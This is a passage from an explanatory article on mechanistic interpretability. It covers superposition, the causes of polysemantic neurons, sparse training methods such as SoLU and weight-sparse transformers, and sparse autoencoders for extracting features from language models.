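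The compressed-sensing limit lets the number of features grow exponentially with the number of dimensions only if the number of active features stays fixed. In the toy model each feature is active with probability *p*, so the number of active features, *k*, is about *pn* and grows with the total, *n*. Substituting this into the formula gives a required dimension of order *np* log(1/*p*). The number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, at a ratio that depends strongly on sparsity. Ignoring constants, the limit is about 22 features per dimension when *p* = 0.01 and about 145 when *p* = 0.001.

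### Dividing up the dimensions

These limits don't tell us which features a network will store or how much space each will get. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as the division of a limited budget. They define the *capacity* of feature *i* as

*Cᵢ* = (*Wᵢ* · *Wᵢ*)² / [(*Wᵢ* · *W₁*)² + (*Wᵢ* · *W₂*)² + …],

where the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has capacity 1, each member of an equal and opposite pair has ½, and an ignored feature has 0. The total is never more than the number of dimensions, but it can be less. For instance, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74, so together they use only 1.47 of their two dimensions.

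The best way to divide capacity among features depends on how the benefit of extra capacity changes as a feature receives more. Suppose two equally important features must divide one dimension, and the loss from a feature with capacity *C* is (1 − *C*)². Splitting the dimension equally gives a total loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while giving it all to one feature leaves a loss of 1 from the other. If the loss from each feature is instead 1 − *C*², the first half of a dimension helps less than the second half. An equal split then gives a total loss of 1.5, so it is better to give the whole dimension to one feature, which still leaves a loss of 1.

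When capacity is allocated optimally, giving slightly more of it to any feature that shares dimensions would reduce the loss by the same amount. Otherwise, the network could lower the loss by moving capacity from one of these features to another. In the toy model that Scherlis and colleagues solved, which uses quadratic activations, the most important features therefore have their own dimensions, less important ones share, and the least important have no capacity. Sharing was more common when the inputs were sparser or had higher *kurtosis*, a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare, extreme values.

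Elhage and colleagues had independently used the same quantity, which they called *feature dimensionality*. They trained a network with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features and found that the capacities clustered at particular fractions. Features in opposite pairs had a capacity of ½, those in triangles ⅔, those in tetrahedrons ¾ and those in pentagons ⅖. As features became rarer, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed at ½ over a wide range instead of falling smoothly. They suspect that this geometry is at least partly peculiar to their toy model. All the features in that experiment were independent, equally important and equally sparse, which is unlikely in a real network.

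*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves how large the benefit of superposition can be. Its model replaces the ReLU with an odd power, *t^q*, and has no bias. All features are equally important, and their values are equally likely to be positive or negative. The power suppresses small interference much as a ReLU with a negative bias does. If *q* = 3, an overlap of 0.3 shrinks to 0.027, while a value of 1 is unchanged.

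They measured how much the network reduces the expected squared error compared with always outputting zeros. Without superposition, or with a linear activation, the best possible reduction is of order *pm*. With superposition it can reach order *pm^q*, provided that the layer is large enough, there are more than *m^q* features, and *p* is at most about 1/*m^q*. For ten dimensions and *q* = 3, each feature would be active in at most about one in 1,000 inputs, and the benefit would be comparable to that of 1,000 separate dimensions, up to a constant factor. In simulations with 10 and 15 dimensions, results for very sparse inputs followed the predicted pattern.

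The proof shows that good weights exist, but not that a network will learn them. It uses a construction from finite fields, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner think training is unlikely to produce anything so structured. For less sparse inputs, their upper and lower limits no longer match, so the size of the benefit is still unknown.

### A different problem from disentanglement?

Elhage and colleagues contrast their problem with disentanglement. Disentanglement researchers have to impose a privileged basis, whereas a layer of neurons already has one, and many neurons respond cleanly to a single feature. A polysemantic neuron is then an anomaly that needs explaining. If superposition is the explanation, choosing better axes cannot give each feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes. The difference in basis follows from how the two kinds of network are built, but the claim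 that superposition causes polysemantic neurons in real networks was still a hypothesis.

They next contrast a few important variables with many rare features that matter only together. They only conjecture that superposition of these rare features makes generative models hard to disentangle.

The conjecture cannot account for every difficulty described earlier. The pictures of hearts, ovals and squares had only a few factors, all always active, and the models had more latents than factors, so the toy model would predict no superposition. Yet methods often failed to separate the factors, and the theorem of Locatello and colleagues rules out a general solution even with a latent for every factor. Superposition could be an additional obstacle for richer data, such as ordinary photographs or text.

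Elhage and colleagues also speculate that the Gaussian prior may encourage superposition. A sparse feature is far from Gaussian, but a sum of many independent ones comes closer. For example, a feature that is zero 95% of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability has a kurtosis of 20, while a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. A latent that adds up 100 such independent features has a kurtosis of about 3.2. A training penalty that pulls latents towards a Gaussian distribution could therefore favour latents that mix many rare features over latents that each follow one. Elhage and colleagues did not test whether this effect is strong enough to matter in a trained VAE, where mixing also makes the image harder to reconstruct. The priors with a peak at zero that Bengio and colleagues had suggested for sparse factors would remove this particular pressure.

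## Does superposition explain polysemantic neurons in real networks, and can it be trained away?

Superposition probably causes some of the polysemanticity in real networks, but nobody knows how much. Researchers can observe that a neuron is polysemantic, but superposition is a hypothesis about the cause, and several other causes would produce the same neurons. Researchers have trained language models whose units are much easier to interpret. However, none of these models has only interpretable units, and the most interpretable ones are small and need a lot of compute for what they can do.

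### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Researchers had observed polysemantic neurons before superposition was proposed to explain them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning to a 2016 study of facets by Nguyen and colleagues, and notes that neuroscientists usually call it *mixed selectivity*. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call the observation polysemanticity and the hypothesis superposition. They also admit that interpretability researchers often treated superposition as the default explanation because it seemed intuitively compelling, despite little evidence.

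Neurons could also be polysemantic without superposition if the features fit into the layer but do not line up with its neurons, as in the rotated code for stripes and fur. Some change of basis would then give each feature its own axis, which is impossible under superposition. A dictionary with more directions than the layer has neurons would therefore reveal additional features only under superposition.

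A network may also mix two properties because its task calls for the mixture. For example, a network that has to multiply *x* and *y* can use the identity *xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4, with some neurons responding to *x* + *y* and others to *x* − *y*. A neuron that responds to *x* + *y* fires when either number is large, so it looks polysemantic, even though there are only two features in two dimensions. If this is the cause, the properties that a neuron mixes should also interact in the network's output, and the mixing should persist when both properties are always present. This probably doesn't explain a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

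Another possibility is a non-linear code, in which a neuron might signal one thing when weakly active and another when strongly active. In a linear code, doubling the whole activation vector gives the same features at twice the strength, so a change in meaning would be evidence against linearity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* reports such changes after scaling the activations of one layer of InceptionV1. Still, linear probes and edits along single directions work for many properties, so non-linear codes probably explain only a minority of cases.

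A network may even have no individual features. In the four-unit binary code for the sixteen coloured shapes, for example, only the whole pattern has a meaning. Such a code would suit a network that memorises arbitrary facts. Its units would be active for a large share of inputs, whereas superposition needs sparse features that each have their own direction.

Polysemanticity can also arise by accident. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2023 that it occurs even in networks with more than enough neurons for every feature. Random starting weights sometimes link two features most strongly to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. Suppose each of 100 features is assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons. There are 4,950 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so we would expect about five pairs to share one. With 10,000 neurons, we would expect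 about 0.5. On this account, which features share a neuron depends on the random seed, and some sharing remains even when there are enough neurons to make superposition unnecessary. Bau and colleagues' finding that a wider layer had more concept detectors is consistent with both superposition and accidental sharing.

Some neurons may look polysemantic because nobody has recognised the single concept they represent. Elhage and colleagues could not rule out that a cat's paw and the front of a car have something deep in common, but they thought it simpler to assume that the network had grouped unrelated features. Similarly, a neuron in a language model that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may seem to combine two concepts when it only detects the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that shared word forms confound existing measures of polysemanticity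 and superposition.

### What trained networks show

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for features in language models with *sparse probes*, linear classifiers limited to a few neurons. If one neuron predicts a property well, that neuron may be dedicated to it. If the probe needs several neurons, and each also responds to other things, the features probably share neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) summarises the results. Early layers mostly represented structures such as compound words with polysemantic neurons in superposition, while middle layers had monosemantic neurons for broader context, such as a text's programming language. Larger models had sparser and more specific representations on average.

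This pattern fits the toy models, because there are many compound words and each is rare, while there are few programming languages and each stays present for a whole document. But a probe on a handful of neurons would also succeed if the layer used a rotated code in which each direction involves only those neurons. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the layer represents more compound words than it has neurons, but a probe tests only the properties that someone thought to label.

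Elhage and colleagues found a related sign when they compared models of different sizes. A neuron for hexadecimal text in a small model seemed to split into several neurons in a larger one, each for a particular hexadecimal character. We would expect this if the small model lacked room for the finer features, but the larger model might also have learned distinctions that the smaller one never made.

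Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) connected superposition to *scaling laws*, which describe the regular fall in a model's loss as the model grows. Two random directions in *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves this interference. They proposed that interference contributes much of the loss, and reported that the loss of open language models falls roughly in inverse proportion to width. Shi and colleagues list scaling laws among the phenomena that superposition might explain. Even if the proposal is right, it doesn't explain why a particular neuron is polysemantic, because overlaps between directions stay the same when we rotate the axes.

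Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this more directly in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained small language models on children's stories. In their main model, each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on a signal at any one time, which forces the neurons to specialise. They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these sparse layers, which it did fairly accurately.

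The smaller layer's neurons were polysemantic. Each drew 80% of its activity from roughly 150 sparse neurons, while each sparse neuron concentrated 80% of its activity on about 20 neurons in the smaller layer. One neuron in the smaller layer combined four unrelated sparse neurons, including one that promoted body parts after the word "own" and one that promoted verbs after "they". Sparse neurons that often fired together tended to share the same neurons in the smaller layer, much as correlated features ended up side by side in the toy networks when space was short.

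The experiment shows that compressing many sparse features into few neurons produces polysemantic neurons in a language model, but not that ordinary training produces them for the same reason. Other results in the same paper complicate that explanation. Korznikov and colleagues scored neurons by having a language model describe each one from the contexts that activate it most, then use the description to guess whether the neuron would be active in new contexts. Random guessing would score 0.5.

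| Model | Neurons per layer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| At most eight active at once | 8,192 | 0.866 |

If a shortage of neurons were the only cause of polysemantic neurons, an ordinary layer with 32 times as many neurons should have much cleaner ones, but the score rose by only about 0.1. Superposition could still explain this small gain, because the widest ordinary model also predicted text better than the sparse one and so may have used its extra neurons to represent more features. Accidental sharing and rotated codes could explain the gain equally well.

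The hypothesis also predicts that superposition should be absent in tasks that need few features. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, tested this on a one-layer version of PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts quantities such as electricity use and weather. He trained sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary for a layer's activations, with 0.5, 1 or 4 times as many latents as the layer had neurons. He then replaced the activations with each autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much the forecasts worsened. If the layer had many hidden features, the largest dictionary should have preserved the forecasts much better than the smallest.

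The average difference between them was 0.214%, so in the narrowest layers, which had 32 neurons, 16 latents did nearly as well as 128. Amplifying the ten most active latents fivefold also changed the forecasts very little.

A third test was less clear. If the layer used superposition, a large dictionary should have few unused latents, so Yıldırım counted the latents that never fired. On the road-traffic data, more than half never fired at three of the four forecasting distances, but on the other data sets no more than about 7% were unused. The larger dictionaries also reconstructed the activations better, so the layer may contain extra structure that the forecasts barely depend on. The results support Yıldırım's claim, which is only that good forecasts do not require superposition. The theory predicts these results for an easy task, so they don't count against superposition in language models.

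*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the usual view of language models by reporting that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the latents of sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. In another task, small sets of neurons encoded an intermediate step, such as identifying a city's state before naming that state's capital. These results weaken the practical case for abandoning neurons. But a polysemantic neuron can still work without interference on one task, because the other things it responds to seldom appear in the test sentences.

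### Making neurons compete

The closest heirs of the disentanglement programme build networks whose units should be clean from the start. Elhage and colleagues tried this by changing the activation function. Transformers often use GeLU, which is approximately *x* · sigmoid(1.7*x*) and acts on each neuron separately. The *softmax linear unit* (SoLU) makes the neurons of a layer compete:

SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *xᵢ* · exp(*xᵢ*) / (exp(*x₁*) + exp(*x₂*) + …).

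The fraction is large only for neurons that are much more active than the rest. In a layer of four neurons, a feature of strength 4 that lies along one neuron gives the input (4, 0, 0, 0), which becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and keeps 95% of its strength. The same feature spread evenly across the neurons gives (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length but becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and keeps only 25%. Training should therefore favour features that line up with neurons.

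The change made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by following the SoLU with a LayerNorm, which rescales the activation vector to a standard spread. With it, models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

Members of the team measured interpretability by spending one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations, without knowing which model it came from. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. At the largest size, 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%. The team tested 60 neurons from each model, so the gap at 64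 layers is about five neurons and could easily be chance. A model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU was responsible for only part of the gain.

The LayerNorm also seems to have kept some features hidden. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but the LayerNorm enlarges it again unless a feature aligned with a neuron dominates the vector. To look for this effect, one researcher sorted around 1,000 text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron, but hidden features would produce this pattern. Later work also made the team more pessimistic about the 60% figure, because a neuron's strong activations can seem to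 reflect one feature while its weaker ones reflect several.

Elhage and colleagues took the recovery in performance as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition, because the model got worse when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when an added LayerNorm let them return. However, they had originally added the LayerNorm to make training easier, and easier training may account for part of the recovery.

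### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections instead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. Having so few connections makes it hard to spread a concept over many neurons.

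For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, the part of the model that can do the task alone. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. At the same accuracy, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code about equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the model does depend on these parts.

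The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two values. The first marks any opening quote, and the second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first value to find the opening quote and the second to choose the matching closing quote.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal should fade as the list gets longer. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. That successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence for their account of the circuit than a plausible description of the inputs already studied. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

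These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Wider models improve the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but the team could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists both problems as unsolved. Some nodes in the quotation-mark circuit had a single meaning across all the training data, but others did not. In harder tasks, a concept was often spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may always be useful, or that much wider models would remove it.

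Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether the remaining weights can be understood one at a time. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

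On new text, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed. In another pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31%. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the non-zero weights still have no short explanation. Many of these hardly affect the output, but only about a quarter of the influential weights in the sparse models passed.

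Limiting the number of active neurons, as Korznikov and colleagues did, seems to require fewer resources. Their main model had eight times as many neurons per layer as an ordinary model that predicted stories about as well. Across the 35 models they trained, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. The inactive neurons are set to exactly zero, so they cannot carry features in small activations, as they could with SoLU. But the models have only five layers and were trained on simple stories, and the interpretability score favours strong activations, the same weakness that undermined the 60% figure. It is still unknown whether the same trade-off between active neurons and layer width holds for a large model.

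### Cost or impossibility?

Researchers moved towards decomposing ordinary models after training because of cost and because they doubted whether clean units were possible. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues expected that avoiding superposition during training would be easier than undoing it later, but pointed out that companies would be reluctant to spend millions of dollars more to reach the same performance. Their own method then produced either a model that performed noticeably worse or one that seemed to hide features.

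A year later, many of the same researchers at Anthropic argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) that sparse activations alone would not prevent polysemanticity, because the usual training objective for language models can reward it. Suppose only one neuron in a layer can be active at a time, and the layer has one spare neuron for two equally common features, A and B. The next word is always "apple" after A and always "boat" after B. Without help from a neuron, the model gives the right word a probability of 1 in 1,000.

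Language models are trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the right word. A neuron that responds only to feature A has a loss of 0 for A and 6.9 for B, an average of about 3.5. A neuron that fires for both features and gives each word a probability of one half has a loss of only 0.69 in both cases. The polysemantic neuron does much better, even though the features never overlap and later layers cannot distinguish them. With squared error, both options would have a loss of roughly 0.5.

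This argument applies when neurons are scarce. It shows that clean units aren't guaranteed, but a wide enough model could still have them. The later sparse models suggest that researchers can get most of the way to clean units. For the most capable models, the stronger objection is now the compute required, and Gao and colleagues themselves think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match those models.

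The superposition hypothesis also made it attractive to analyze a finished model instead of training superposition away. If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, researchers can try to learn that list without changing how the model performs. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the move from toy models to sparse autoencoders as a case of theory leading to a practical tool. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

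Gao and colleagues have also tried to combine the two approaches. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps called *bridges* that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. Editing a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

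## How does sparse dictionary learning find features, and what has it found?

Sparse dictionary learning searches for a list of directions that can rebuild every activation vector, using only a few of them at a time. In language models it has found directions for Arabic script, DNA sequences, the verb "left" and the Golden Gate Bridge. These directions are usually easier to interpret than neurons, and changing a model's activations along them changes its output in ways that fit the interpretation. But the reconstructions are imperfect. When researchers at OpenAI replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with their reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

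### From image patches to transformers

The method is much older than the toy models of 2022. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why many cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They described a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns,

patch = *a₁φ₁* + *a₂φ₂* + …,

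where the patterns *φᵢ* are the same for every patch and the weights *aᵢ* differ. They conjectured that any one natural image needs only a few patterns from a large set. Their algorithm therefore minimised the squared error of the sum plus a cost that is higher when many weights are active. For each patch it first found the best weights for the current patterns, and it then adjusted the patterns to reduce the remaining error.

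They trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American Northwest. The vast majority of the patterns came to resemble the small edges that the cells prefer, whereas principal component analysis gives patterns that extend across the whole patch. The researchers also built artificial images from known patterns, and the algorithm recovered those patterns even when they overlapped.

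This dictionary had fewer patterns than a patch has pixels, but the method does not require that. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examined the case with more patterns than effective dimensions. The same patch then has many exact descriptions, and the sparseness penalty determines which one is used.

Researchers next applied the idea to words. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell built word vectors that were sparse and non-negative from the start (*Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, 2012). Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues instead converted existing vectors into sparse ones, for example from 300 dimensions to 3,000, with over 90% of the entries equal to zero (*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, 2015).

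Faruqui and colleagues then tested whether people could interpret the new dimensions. They showed a judge five words, four of which scored highest on one dimension. The judge had to find the intruder, which scored low on that dimension but high on another. For example, the intruder among "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity" was "identity". Three judges found the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% of the time with the sparse ones, where guessing would give 20%. Each figure comes from 100 sets of words, all based on the dimensions that varied most, so we know less about the rest. The sparse vectors also scored an average of 4.2 points higher on standard language tasks.

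An ordinary word embedding gives "tie" a single vector, although the word can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors the senses would have as separate words. In their model of text, a sense that accounts for 70% of a word's uses gets a weight of 0.7. They tested the prediction by merging random pairs of words into invented words and training new vectors. With ten merged pairs, the new vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the predicted sums. The similarity was still above 0.7 when they merged about 90% of the vocabulary.

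A single vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so the vector for "tie" is not enough to identify the word's senses. Arora and colleagues addressed this by requiring all words to share one list of about 2,000 directions in 300 dimensions, with at most five directions per word. The clothing sense of "tie" then has to use the same direction as "trousers" and "blouse". The method found directions in "tie" for clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers, the last of which looks like a mistake.

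To test the senses more systematically, the team had the method pick the true senses of an ambiguous word from 20 candidates. When it chose four candidates per word, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about equally well.

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended the method from fixed word vectors to the vectors inside BERT, which depend on the surrounding sentence. It used one dictionary for all 12 layers. One direction in the dictionary came to represent "left" in the sense of departing. At the input, this direction was equally active for all uses of the word. By layer 4, its activity alone distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained specifically to label parts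 of speech scored 96.3%, though the test covered only this one word.

Another direction seemed to detect strings of adjectives. Yun and colleagues checked this by changing the adjectives in a music review that originally produced an activation of 9.5. The activation was 9.2 with different positive adjectives, 8.2 with negative ones and 6.2 with neutral ones, while an unrelated sentence produced 0. The direction therefore seems to respond to opinion as well as grammar, which a list of its strongest examples would not have shown.

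By 2021, researchers had already used overcomplete sparse dictionaries on a transformer. Arora and colleagues had also written that word senses lie in "linear superposition", meaning a weighted sum. The toy models added a reason why a network would store more directions than it has dimensions, and therefore a reason to use dictionaries on polysemantic neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

The older methods solve a separate optimisation problem to find the weights for each input, which is slow when there are billions of inputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes these weights with a single learned layer instead. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried SAEs on superposition in 2022. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied them to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), as did Bricken and colleagues the same year.

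Researchers first run a finished model on a large amount of text and record the activation vectors *x* of one layer. They leave the model itself unchanged. The autoencoder then computes

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *e*) and *x̂* = *Df* + *b*,

and training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f₁* + *f₂* + …).

The parts do the following:

- The *encoder* *E* has one row of weights for each latent. It takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds that latent's bias from *e* and applies a ReLU, so the latent's value *fᵢ* is never negative. A negative bias makes a latent ignore weak matches.
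- The *decoder* *D* has one column for each latent, which is that latent's direction *dᵢ*. The reconstruction *x̂* is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by *fᵢ*.
- The vector *b* shifts the origin, so the directions only have to describe how activations differ from a fixed point.
- The squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² rewards accurate reconstruction.
- The last term is the *L1 penalty*, which charges for the total activity of the latents. Its weight *λ* sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

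Each direction has a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could double the length of every direction and halve every *fᵢ*, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The objective has the same form as beta-VAE's, but its L1 penalty pulls each latent towards zero, whereas beta-VAE's penalty pulls each latent towards a Gaussian distribution. Olshausen and Field pointed out that one can read a sparseness cost as the negative logarithm of a prior. For the L1 penalty, that prior peaks sharply at zero, the shape Bengio and colleagues had suggested for factors that are usually absent.

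Bricken and colleagues preferred this simple encoder partly for its speed and partly because a powerful optimisation method might recover features from the activations that the model cannot access. An SAE's encoder works much like a layer of the model, so the model should also be able to access whatever the encoder extracts. However, the encoder sometimes gets the features' strengths wrong, even when the SAE's directions for them are perfect.

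### Three directions in a plane

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

*d₁* = (1, 0), *d₂* = (−0.5, 0.87) and *d₃* = (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. In this example, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, as in Cunningham and colleagues' SAEs, and all biases are zero.

If only the second feature is active, with strength 0.8, its dot products with the three directions are −0.4, 0.8 and −0.4. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the correct feature strengths, (0, 0.8, 0).

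Suppose the first feature has strength 0.8 and the second 0.5. The dot product with *d₁* is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the dot product with *d₂* is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. The third dot product is −0.65. The encoder sets the negative value to zero and returns (0.55, 0.1, 0). The two nonzero values correspond to the right features, but each feature lowers the other's reading, and the second falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The squared error of the reconstruction is a quarter of the squared length of *x*.

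The older methods would do better here. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount *t* to all three strengths gives the same activation vector. The exact non-negative codes for this input are therefore (0.8 + *t*, 0.5 + *t*, *t*) with *t* at least 0. The strengths in each code add up to 1.3 + 3*t*. This sum is smallest when *t* = 0, which gives the correct code, so a method that searches for the exact code with the smallest sum would find it.

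| True strengths | Dot products | ReLU encoder | Exact code with the smallest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8, 0) | −0.4, 0.8, −0.4 | (0, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.5, 0) | 0.55, 0.1, −0.65 | (0.55, 0.1, 0) | (0.8, 0.5, 0) |
| (0.9, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.55, 0.1, −0.65 | (0.55, 0.1, 0) | (0.8, 0.5, 0) |

In the last row all three features are active, but the activation vector is the same as in the row above. No method can distinguish the two cases from this vector alone. The search for the smallest sum picks the wrong one because it assumes that few features are active at once.

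Different encoder weights would not solve the problem in the second row. If *x* has the coordinates (*u*, *v*), the first feature's strength is *u* + 0.58*v* when the second feature is active, but *u* − 0.58*v* when the third is active instead. A single weighted sum followed by a ReLU cannot compute both. Training can only find a compromise between them, and the resulting errors matter less if the features seldom occur together.

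### TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

The L1 penalty causes a further error because it increases with the strength of each active latent, as well as with the number of active latents. Suppose a single feature has strength 0.8 and its latent has activation *f*. The loss is (0.8 − *f*)² + *λf*, which is smallest at *f* = 0.8 − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.2, the SAE gives an activation of 0.7 instead of 0.8, even though no other feature interferes.

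*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) removed this shrinkage with the *TopK* activation function, an idea from 2013. TopK keeps the *k* largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. This guarantees sparsity, so the loss needs only the squared error and there is no *λ* to tune. With the same number of active latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version, and the gap grew with the size of the dictionary. TopK does not fix the interference between overlapping directions, so with *k* = 2 the encoder above would still return (0.55, 0.1, 0).

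TopK also gives every input the same number of active latents, although some texts presumably contain more features than others. BatchTopK, a later variant, fixes only the average number across a batch of inputs.

*JumpReLU*, which researchers at Google DeepMind applied to SAEs in 2024, gives each latent its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. Suppose interference of 0.1 often reaches a latent when its feature is absent. A bias of −0.1 would remove the interference, as in the toy networks, but would also lower a true value of 0.8 to 0.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 would remove the interference and keep the 0.8.

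In a large dictionary, a latent for a general concept can stop activating on specific examples of that concept. Bussmann and colleagues introduced *Matryoshka* SAEs in 2025 to address this problem. Suppose a model represents a lion with two perpendicular directions, one for animals and one for lions, each at strength 1. A dictionary with a separate latent for each direction incurs an L1 penalty of 2. If the "lion" latent instead points along the diagonal between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation by itself with a penalty of 1.41. The "animal" latent then doesn't activate on lions, so it no longer represents animals in general. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together, each containing the smaller ones, and each must reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. The smallest dictionary has too few latents to represent every species separately, so training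 favors an "animal" latent that also activates on lions.

Large dictionaries also waste latents, because some stop responding to any input during training and then no longer receive a training signal. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these *dead* latents to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died if nothing was done to prevent it. They started the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and added a second loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining error. Only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest dictionary were dead.

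### Are the latents easier to interpret than neurons?

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small language models, mainly on the residual stream. To score latents, they had a language model write descriptions of them and test those descriptions, much as Korznikov and colleagues later did for neurons. Cunningham and colleagues' score was the correlation between a latent's predicted and actual activity.

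Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 latents per layer and did the same for the layer's own units, random directions, and directions from PCA and ICA. The latents scored much higher in the early layers, but by layer 4 they scored only about as well as the ICA directions, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues note that later features may be harder to describe from the input because they are better explained by their effect on the output. The quality of the descriptions varied even in an early layer, with the first five latents in layer 1 scoring 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

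The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its individual units are a weak baseline for SAE latents. Bricken and colleagues used a stronger baseline, the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. They excluded 168 dead latents and another 292 that were active on less than one token in a million.

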